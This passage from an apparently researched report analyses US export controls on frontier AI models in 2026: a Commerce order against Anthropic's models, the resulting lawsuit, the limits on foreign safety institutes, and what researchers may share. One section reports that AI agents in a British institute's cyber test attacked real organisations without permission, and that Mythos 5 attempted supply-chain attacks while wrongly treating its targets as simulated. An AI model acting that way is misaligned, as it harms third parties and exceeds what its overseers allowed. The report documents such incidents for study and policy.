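Harvard Law Review's answer relies on a comparison with compiled programs, which are exempt from the deemed-export rule even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who ask a few dozen questions a day and don't train models. It is weaker for a company that automates millions of questions, because distillation can work well at that scale. But the sensible response to that danger would be to limit bulk use rather than block ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian programmer who wants help with a function.

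Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that the controlled technology is in the model's individual answers. That would avoid the difficulty about release, since every user receives the answer. But it would justify requiring a licence only for particular answers, and Lutnick required one for the models as a whole, before anyone had asked them anything.

Some of Anthropic's own staff work directly with the weights and source code, and showing these to a foreign colleague fits the ordinary meaning of a deemed export. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the researchers who build and study the models and weakest for the public.

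### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress supports the view that BIS lacked authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport and transfer. Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through cloud services.

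The Remote Access Security Act's definition of remote access is broad enough to cover AI models. Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, summarises it as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. The definition would cover a Chinese postdoc in California who queried a model on a server in Virginia. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could impose controls only after a finding that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

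Mayer Brown argued that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The inference is fair, particularly since BIS's own opinions supported it, but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is not strong evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins reported. It was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it and its Senate companion. The bill was therefore not law when Lutnick sent either of his June letters. If Congress enacts it, a future order like this one would be much harder to challenge by arguing that access is not an export.

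### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Even if access counts as an export, section 744.22 is aimed at military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require licences for civilians from other countries too, such as a nurse in Norway.

The best defence of extending the ban beyond Russia and China is that the regulation also covers the risk of diversion, where an item goes to one person and ends up with another. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account under a Norwegian name. Anthropic admitted that it had no reliable way of telling who its users were, so a ban limited to Russia and China might not have kept their intelligence services out. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, which would make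 the danger more than theoretical if true.

But the same reasoning would justify requiring a licence for Americans, since the officer could as easily use an American name. A rule based on nationality works only if the company can check nationality, and if Anthropic could, a ban on nationals of a few countries would have been enough. The order protected the models from foreign spies only because Anthropic turned them off for everybody.

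The diversion argument is even weaker for Anthropic's employees. Anthropic knew who they were and could have given BIS a list. Officials could then have restricted only individuals with worrying ties, or nationals of the countries named in the regulation, without restricting a Canadian researcher, for example. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. Harvard Law Review added that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

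### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated and did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software for lawyers and used Fable 5 to build and run it. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 23 June, the company filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington.

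Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying competitors would move ahead while it waited. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said the government had exceeded three statutes: the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act behind most US sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

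Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers act protects from restriction along with things like books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR lack this limit. However, section 4817 has a similar one, so the argument might have worked against one of Lutnick's two grounds. Legion would still have had to explain how protection for existing materials applies to an answer that a model writes only when asked.

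Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never had to decide it, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had really been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

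Once the controls ended, a judge had little left to order. The government has therefore used a doubtful power without losing it. Another order lasting less than three weeks could easily also end before a court ruled on it.

### What foreign researchers lost

Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the company's newest models without a licence, which is the order's clearest documented effect on researchers. Fortune (2026) and Anthropic both confirm that the order covered these employees. The restriction lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. For example, a British safety researcher on a visa who had tested Fable 5 for months before its release would have needed government permission to continue, but could still have used Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect.

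Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements how many employees were affected or which projects stopped. The public record shows that foreign researchers lost access to models they may have helped make, but not how much safety work the company delayed or abandoned as a result.

Researchers outside the company lost access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, was evaluating the models when Anthropic switched them off. American researchers also lost access, even though the order did not apply to them, so the shutdown interrupted far more work than the licence requirement alone would have.

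If The Information was right, officials had already considered and dropped an industry-wide ban on foreign staff. The Anthropic order briefly did much the same thing at one company, which makes the report more believable but does not prove that officials were reviving that plan.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had agreed to limit its customers at the government's request, and the limit was not an export control on its foreign employees.

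### What lawyers expected next

Law firms warned of wider effects, most of which depend on BIS using the same reasoning again. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. HSF Kramer thought that businesses abroad might hesitate to depend on American models that could suddenly become unavailable, and that multinational teams might struggle if only some members could use a tool.

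Under Mayer Brown's broad reading of the order, a company could need a licence whenever a foreign employee helps develop or maintain its AI systems, or a foreign customer uses them. Under its narrow reading, BIS was worried only about models with unusual hacking abilities. The withdrawal on 30 June fits the narrow reading better, because Commerce lifted the controls once it was satisfied about the risk from these two models.

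The threat of another order may influence developers even if BIS never sends one. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the June model review scheme was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the scheme. A developer with many foreign researchers has more to lose from another order, and might respond to the threat by moving those researchers away from its most advanced work. There is no documented case of a company doing so because of the June order.

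Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead specify which technical features make a model a concern, by publishing a control in the holding category it had once used for satellite-image software. Developers would then know before a release whether their foreign staff needed licences. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

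## Foreign safety institutes and work with China, 2025 to December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's models when the June order led the company to switch them off. The institute regularly tested American models before their release, which required the developers' agreement. It also ran joint tests with other governments' institutes, mostly on models that anyone could download. Export policy disrupted the tests that depended on developers' agreement but barely affected the joint tests.

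### Joint tests by the international network

Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then its members had run three joint tests:

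| Date | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | General knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

For the February 2025 test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The network found two problems that a team working only in English would have missed: safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI model's reliability as a grader also varied by language.

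The July test was mainly about how to test agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), because few people had much experience doing so. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

Export controls hardly affected these tests. The institutes exchanged prompts, methods and results. The models in the first two tests had published weights, and the tasks in the third came from public benchmarks, so most of the material was outside the EAR. The United States helped lead the first test, but the network did not name it among the participants in the other two.

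### British tests before release

A safety institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The British institute had its own voluntary arrangements. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published reports on both.

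The developers later gave the testers deeper access to their systems. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes this voluntary work, which both companies reported in autumn 2025. OpenAI, for example, gave the British testers versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in return. Anthropic let testers attack prototypes of its filters and redesigned part of its safeguards after one of their findings.

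In these arrangements, the developers gave the institute access and some confidential details of their safeguards, but did not have to hand over any weights. The institute sent unpublished findings to the developers and published some of its results. In April 2026, for instance, it said that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first model of that class, "represents a step up over previous frontier models", as quoted in MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. The institute also offers its testing toolkit, Inspect, for free so that other teams can repeat its work.

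Meanwhile, the US government was expanding its own AI testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements made that May with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government therefore needed British help less than in 2024, when its own institute was new.

### After the June order

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption from the June order, which ended after 18 days. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

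The order also worried institutes that had no tests under way. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any further action of this kind. Yoo (2026) reported this in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, based on an interview with Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute. Kim was also concerned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

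The request was modest. Advance notice would have let the institutes finish a test or save their results before losing a model, but it would not have given them any say in the decision.

Two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that in July the administration began deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials made requests that companies felt unable to refuse.

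That same month, one of the British institute's tests went wrong. Its staff had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, running it 122 times across several models with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later.

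The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with something that other people's systems rely on). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

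### Why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a small group of approved organisations. The British institute had not tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The article cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

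No known export rule explains this. Lutnick had withdrawn the June controls, and the unenforced 2025 control on weights never applied to remote access. BIS could have sent Anthropic another private letter, but nobody has reported one.

Government pressure is a better explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

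Anthropic's launch announcement is consistent with that account. The company described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. It did not mention the institute.

However, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that at around the same time the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. OpenAI may have finished its American review earlier, or officials may have been more worried about Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards. Anthropic may also have been more cautious after the June shutdown.

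The White House request is enough to explain Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, though it does not rule out that the company was punishing the institute for publicising the July incident. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to the institute's findings. Anthropic could have refused the request, which was not legally binding, but the administration had already shown that it could act against a company it considered uncooperative.

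The institute could still have tested the underlying model after Anthropic released it to the public as Fable 5.1, but that version has extra safeguards that stop it from doing some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Those are among the tasks the institute most wants to test, and a tester who cannot turn the safeguards off learns little about what the model could do without them.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access. The Cabinet Office stressed that it still worked with Anthropic, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". British officials privately worried about a protectionist trend among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

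### The request and its reversal

The White House request extended beyond the Mythos models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

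Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the model to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations. The page doesn't say that they must be American, or whether the British institute tested the model first. The reversal removed an obstacle but did not require any company to give the institute access.

All of this happened without a licence application, a published rule or a court case. An informal request is in some ways harder for a foreign institute to deal with than an export control, because the institute cannot read the request's terms, apply for an exception or tell when the request has ended.

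### Whether allies need their own tests

The administration said it went first to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. This makes sense for a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anyone with early access can find flaws in systems before their owners fix them, and each additional tester is another place where somebody might steal access. The July incident also showed that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test, although American testers run similar risks.

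RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different groups different levels of access. It objects mainly that outsiders cannot see how Washington sets those levels. For example, the threshold for the voluntary previews under the June executive order is classified. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, publicly sets out officials' powers to demand information or test a model, though RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

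Chatham House objected more broadly that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis. The network's test in ten languages supports this. American testers have less reason to check whether a model gives dangerous advice in Telugu than whether it helps with a cyberattack in English. Because foreign institutes design their tests differently, they may also find things that American ones miss.

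A short American head start seems easy to defend for a model that only a few vetted organisations will use, but it is much harder to defend for one like Opus 5.5 if the company is about to sell it around the world. British people would then be using a model their own government had not been allowed to examine, and a foreign spy could sign up for it on the same day. The institute would have had a more dangerous version, without some of the safeguards, but it had handled such versions for years. If the American review ends just before release, "Washington first" in practice leaves Britain no chance to test the model beforehand.

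This disagreement matters less if tests before release are not very informative. RUSI pointed out that developers admit that many of their tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and that results depend on the software around the model. That is a good reason not to treat early access as a prize, and also a reason to want more than one team doing the tests.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by two British researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. They recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access to frontier AI directly with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They compared the problem to satellite navigation, where the possibility that America might deny others its GPS signal helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

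A guarantee between governments would address the right problem, since a government caused the June shutdown. But Washington would presumably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for the shutdown.

### What rivals can share at low risk

Working with Britain, an ally, is mainly a question of trust and timing, but American officials have to assume that China may use whatever it learns. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for research that would still be worth doing together. It judges areas of safety research by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

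They concluded that two areas may be suitable. One is verification, meaning ways to check that a developer or country is keeping its promises, such as not training a model above an agreed size. The other is shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for what to report after an accident. Better accident reporting does not make anyone's model more powerful. Verification is useful only if both sides trust the method, which is a reason to develop it together.

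Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share safely. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to contain some knowledge of how to make one, and a rival could learn from the results where the model is strong. Publishing a test of whether models give wrong medical advice carries far less risk. Both are "evaluations", so it is often more useful to distinguish between individual tests than to treat them as one category.

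Export law doesn't follow these judgements closely, so a topic can be a good candidate for cooperation in principle and still need a licence. For example, some verification proposals rely on AI chips that record how their owners use them. An American engineer who wanted to work out an unpublished design for such a chip with a Chinese colleague would face the controls on chip technology, which are among the strictest in the EAR.

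The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) focuses more on what research is needed than on what is safe to share. It came out of an April 2025 meeting that brought together researchers from leading American developers and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It also argues that competitors have a common interest in some safety research, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

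The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring, because a government that learns how to get past another country's AI safeguards could use that knowledge in an attack, whereas Boeing has no wish to make an Airbus crash. The consensus is good evidence that Chinese and American scientists agree on what the problems are, but it does not bind either government, and some findings about those problems may still be unsafe to share.

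### China's own restrictions

China restricts sharing as well. In August 2020 its government added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content to individual users. Chinese companies need a licence to transfer these abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might give away secrets. This was reportedly not a formal ban, but a researcher in Beijing might find it hard to ignore.

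Chinese models have been easier for foreigners to study than American ones because many Chinese developers publish their weights. In 2025 CAISI downloaded and tested models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, without needing the company's permission. It found that agents built on these models were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. A Chinese institute could not examine the inside of a closed American model without the developer's permission.

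### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

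The incident channel is similar to the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues thought suitable for rivals. If an agent in a British or American test had attacked a hospital in Shanghai in July, Chinese officials might have thought the attack was deliberate. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong, and which systems the agent had reached, could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. The message would not have needed to include the model's weights, the test code or the agent's technique.

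## What researchers can share under the rules of December 2026

This section uses the imaginary American laboratory, its Chinese postdoc and its colleague in London to show how the rules, as they stood in early December 2026, apply to eight things that safety researchers commonly want to do. The answers are not legal advice. A laboratory with a real case should take it to its export control office or a lawyer, because the result often depends on one small fact.

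In most of the eight cases, no entry on the Commerce Control List describes what the researcher wants to share. Several other rules can still apply, depending mainly on who the recipient is and what they plan to do.

### Rules that apply without a list entry

The Entity List is the first thing to check when a partner is abroad. Many organisations on it need a licence to receive anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which are not on the Commerce Control List. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a university on the list for years. An American can still send a listed university a published paper, but not necessarily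 the unpublished scripts behind it. Showing something to a visiting scholar who is still on a listed university's payroll is also risky, because it may count as giving it to the university.

The EAR also restrict certain end uses. An exporter needs a licence to send even an EAR99 item abroad if it knows the item is for a use such as chemical or biological weapons or military intelligence in China. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS can infer it if someone deliberately ignored the evidence. Berkeley Lab explains that exporters therefore need to weigh the information they receive in the normal course of business and look further if something seems wrong. A laboratory doesn't have to hire investigators, but it can't ignore a partner's web page that describes work for an intelligence agency.

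Section 744.6 of the EAR (15 CFR 744.6) restricts people's activities rather than items. A "US person" needs a licence to support weapons of mass destruction or certain foreign military-intelligence work, and support includes any service or job they know may help. The rule can apply even if they use only published information. Anyone inside the United States is a US person here, so the Chinese postdoc is a foreign person when a colleague shares controlled code with them, but a US person when they advise someone else. People apply for the licence through BIS's ordinary online licensing system, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

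In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how these limits apply to training AI models for others. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises the guidance. It concerns training for organisations headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that the EAR call Country Group D:5 and that includes China. Three activities may need a licence if the person involved knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

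- sending advanced chips to whoever will do the training
- letting them use advanced chips that are already abroad
- helping with the training, if the helper is a US person

The guidance does not cover all help with training models for Chinese organisations. An American who helps a Beijing hospital train a model to read X-rays is outside it, unless the American knows that the model has another purpose. But BIS also warned foreign organisations that it might put them on the Entity List for training models that could support the uses the guidance covers, even if they had broken no rule. A British university could therefore be put on the list for a legal project.

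The guidance also affects researchers who borrow a Chinese partner's computers. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips may violate the EAR, because they were probably designed or made with American technology and without the necessary licence. It promised not to pursue people who obtain such a chip solely to find out what it can do. That promise would not cover a safety test run on a partner's Huawei cluster, since the researcher would be studying the model and not the chip.

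Finally, the Treasury's sanctions can block services as well as goods, so a laboratory that can lawfully let a researcher in Beijing query its model may be unable to do the same for one in Tehran. Some sanctions name individuals and companies, which may be in countries under no embargo, so the laboratory has to check users' names as well as their locations.

### Posting a paper with its code

Suppose the laboratory posts an interpretability paper and the code for its experiments on a public website. Once anyone can download and redistribute them, they are published and outside the EAR, so the laboratory needs no licence, whoever reads them. This is the most certain of the eight answers.

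If a paper contains technical data about an item on the US Munitions List, the State Department expects its authors to get approval before making that data public.

If a Chinese military-intelligence unit asks why a piece of code keeps crashing, an American who answers may be providing support under section 744.6, even though the code was free to download.

### Publishing model weights

The rule for published information also covers model weights, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The laboratory can post the weights of its new model without an export licence, and a university on the Entity List can download them.

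Whether released weights count as published depends on the terms of the release. If the laboratory gives copies only to approved applicants who may not pass them on, the weights are still unpublished. Most recipients still wouldn't need an export licence, but a listed university would. If recipients may pass the weights on under the same terms, the weights probably count as published. The regulations do not address the many "open" licences that restrict what users may do.

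BIS could also try to block a release with an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. If Anthropic had responded by posting the weights online, a court might have had to decide whether publication freed them from the EAR or was the export that the letter restricted. Without such a letter, the laboratory can be fairly confident that publishing its weights frees them from the EAR.

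### Sending closed weights to a British institute

The laboratory now wants to send the AI Security Institute a copy of the weights and keep them secret from everyone else. BIS has repealed its control on the weights of large models, so a general-purpose model's weights are normally EAR99 and the laboratory needs no licence.

The answer is fairly certain for an ordinary language model. It is less certain for a specialised model, such as one built to design advanced chips, because an entry written for other software or technology might cover it. An is-informed letter naming the model would reverse the answer immediately.

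Before the institute gives a copy to a partner in another country, it has to check the destination and the recipient as an American exporter would. The laboratory could put this requirement in the contract, along with its own terms on how the institute stores the file.

### Showing safety code to a Chinese postdoc

Suppose the laboratory has written a program that tests whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and the Chinese postdoc wants to read the source code. If the laboratory intends to publish the code and is free to do so, the code is outside the EAR. If it plans to keep the code private, the code is probably EAR99. In either case, the laboratory can show the postdoc the code without a licence.

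Whether code is controlled depends mostly on what it does. A program that questions a model and scores its answers is very unlikely to be on the control list. One that develops new tools for breaking into computers might be, and exports to China would then be among the most likely to need a licence. The laboratory should also find out where each part came from, because a test that is harmless in itself may include a vendor's controlled module. Stony Brook University tells researchers to find out the classification of material from sponsors, partners and vendors before giving a foreign person access.

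If the postdoc takes the code to Beijing on a laptop, that is an ordinary export to China. This makes little difference if the code is EAR99 and stays on the laptop, but giving a copy to a former professor at a listed university could require a licence.

### Giving a foreign researcher remote access

The London colleague wants to test the closed model by sending it prompts. Under BIS's opinions on cloud computing, this is not normally an export if the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets out these conditions. A November 2026 rule narrowed BIS's position on large amounts of computing power, but a tester sending prompts uses far too little to be affected.

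So the laboratory normally needs no licence. The same reasoning applies to a tester in Beijing, unless restrictions under section 744.6 or sanctions apply.

This answer is only moderately certain because the June order treated access to Anthropic's models as an export, and no court ruled on whether that was right. A cautious laboratory would rely on BIS's published opinions but keep a way to cut off foreign users quickly.

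Even without another order, the laboratory could need a licence if the tester got the model to reveal controlled information, such as a working design for a missile part. The licence would be for the model's answer, not for the tester's access. The laboratory can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which subjects the tests will cover.

### Sending biological-risk results abroad

Suppose the laboratory has tested whether its model can help someone make a dangerous virus and wants to send a file of the unpublished results to London. Whether it needs a licence depends on what the file contains.

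The laboratory can almost certainly send a table showing that the model answered 7 of 10 questions correctly, because the table doesn't explain how to make a virus. The prompts need more care because a good question can reveal part of the answer. The model's answers are the most likely part to need a licence, since they may contain controlled technology for producing a listed pathogen or toxin. Sending such technology to Britain often requires no licence under the EAR, but if an answer falls under the ITAR, the laboratory needs the State Department's authorisation.

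This is the least certain of the eight cases, partly because BIS has not confirmed that good-faith safety testing falls outside its ban on helping with biological weapons. The sensible course is to send the scores first, with a general account of how the laboratory graded the answers, and to hold back the answers themselves until someone qualified has read them. Until then, recipients in London would know that the model is dangerous but could not check the grading, so mistakes they might have caught could go uncorrected.

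### Joining a project with a military sponsor

The Defense Department might offer to pay for a study of why image classifiers fail, on condition that it approves every paper. Joining the project is not an export, so neither an American researcher nor a Chinese postdoc needs a licence to sign up. But because the sponsor can refuse publication, the work loses the exemption for fundamental research, and the university has to determine the export classification of any unpublished work before the postdoc sees it.

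The project almost certainly loses the exemption. It is much less clear whether the postdoc then needs a licence. If the study uses public photographs and is not aimed at a particular weapon, the work may well be EAR99, in which case the postdoc can take part unless the contract excludes foreigners. If the study aims to improve a listed targeting system, the results are probably technical data under the ITAR, and the State Department would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese citizen.

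The university has its best chance to change the result before it signs the contract. The Defense Department's standard disclosure clause bars contractors from releasing unclassified project information without approval, unless the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research. With that determination, and no other limit on publication or staff, the whole team could normally work together and publish freely.

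### Lending computing time to a Chinese laboratory

A university laboratory in Beijing wants to repeat one of the American laboratory's experiments but lacks the chips, so it asks to borrow computing time. Until November 2026, the American laboratory could generally have agreed, because BIS's 2009 opinion said that supplying computing power alone was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced American chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, although it needed one to buy the same chips for use there. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for buying depended on where the company was headquartered, so exporters had to find out who ultimately owned their customers.

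The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around the chip controls through data centres "in third countries". ("Super Intelligence" is the government's current term for AI.) The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

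BIS attached the new requirement to the chips, whose export it clearly controls, and not to the act of using them remotely. It works at two points:

1. Someone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a covered customer.
2. If a foreign data centre starts supplying that much after it already has the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change in their use as a transfer within the country.

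A covered customer is any entity that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has an ultimate parent that is. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* listed 22 D:5 countries in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The definition covers the Singapore office of a Chinese company but not a Canadian university with Chinese staff. Parts of the rule refer only to "companies", but the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "entity" to describe the requirement itself, so a university in Beijing is probably covered.

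"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The main server version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. It therefore takes about 760 of these chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) to reach the threshold. Perkins Coie equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which gives the same TPP per chip. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

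A group of 760 H100s is a lot of computing power for a safety experiment but little for a leading developer. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, a tenth of the level at which the 2025 rule began to control a model's weights. Because TPP measures speed, the TPP threshold appears to limit how many chips a customer can use at once, but not for how long.

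For the American laboratory, the result depends on where its chips are and how many it lends:

| Loan | Licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| 64 H100s in Ireland, to the Beijing university | No, about 1,000,000 TPP |
| 1,000 H100s in Ireland, to the Beijing university | Yes, about 15,800,000 TPP |
| 1,000 H100s in Ireland, to a Canadian university with Chinese staff | No, the borrower's headquarters are in Canada |
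| 1,000 H100s in California, to the Beijing university | Probably not |

The California loan is a harder case because BIS describes the data centres as "overseas" in one passage and "wherever located" in another. But the requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these has happened if the laboratory bought its chips in the United States and keeps them there.

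Splitting a large loan between sites may not help. According to Morrison Foerster, the count covers "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. The firm advises the industry to comment on how BIS calculates the total, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, but has announced no similar exemption for safety research.

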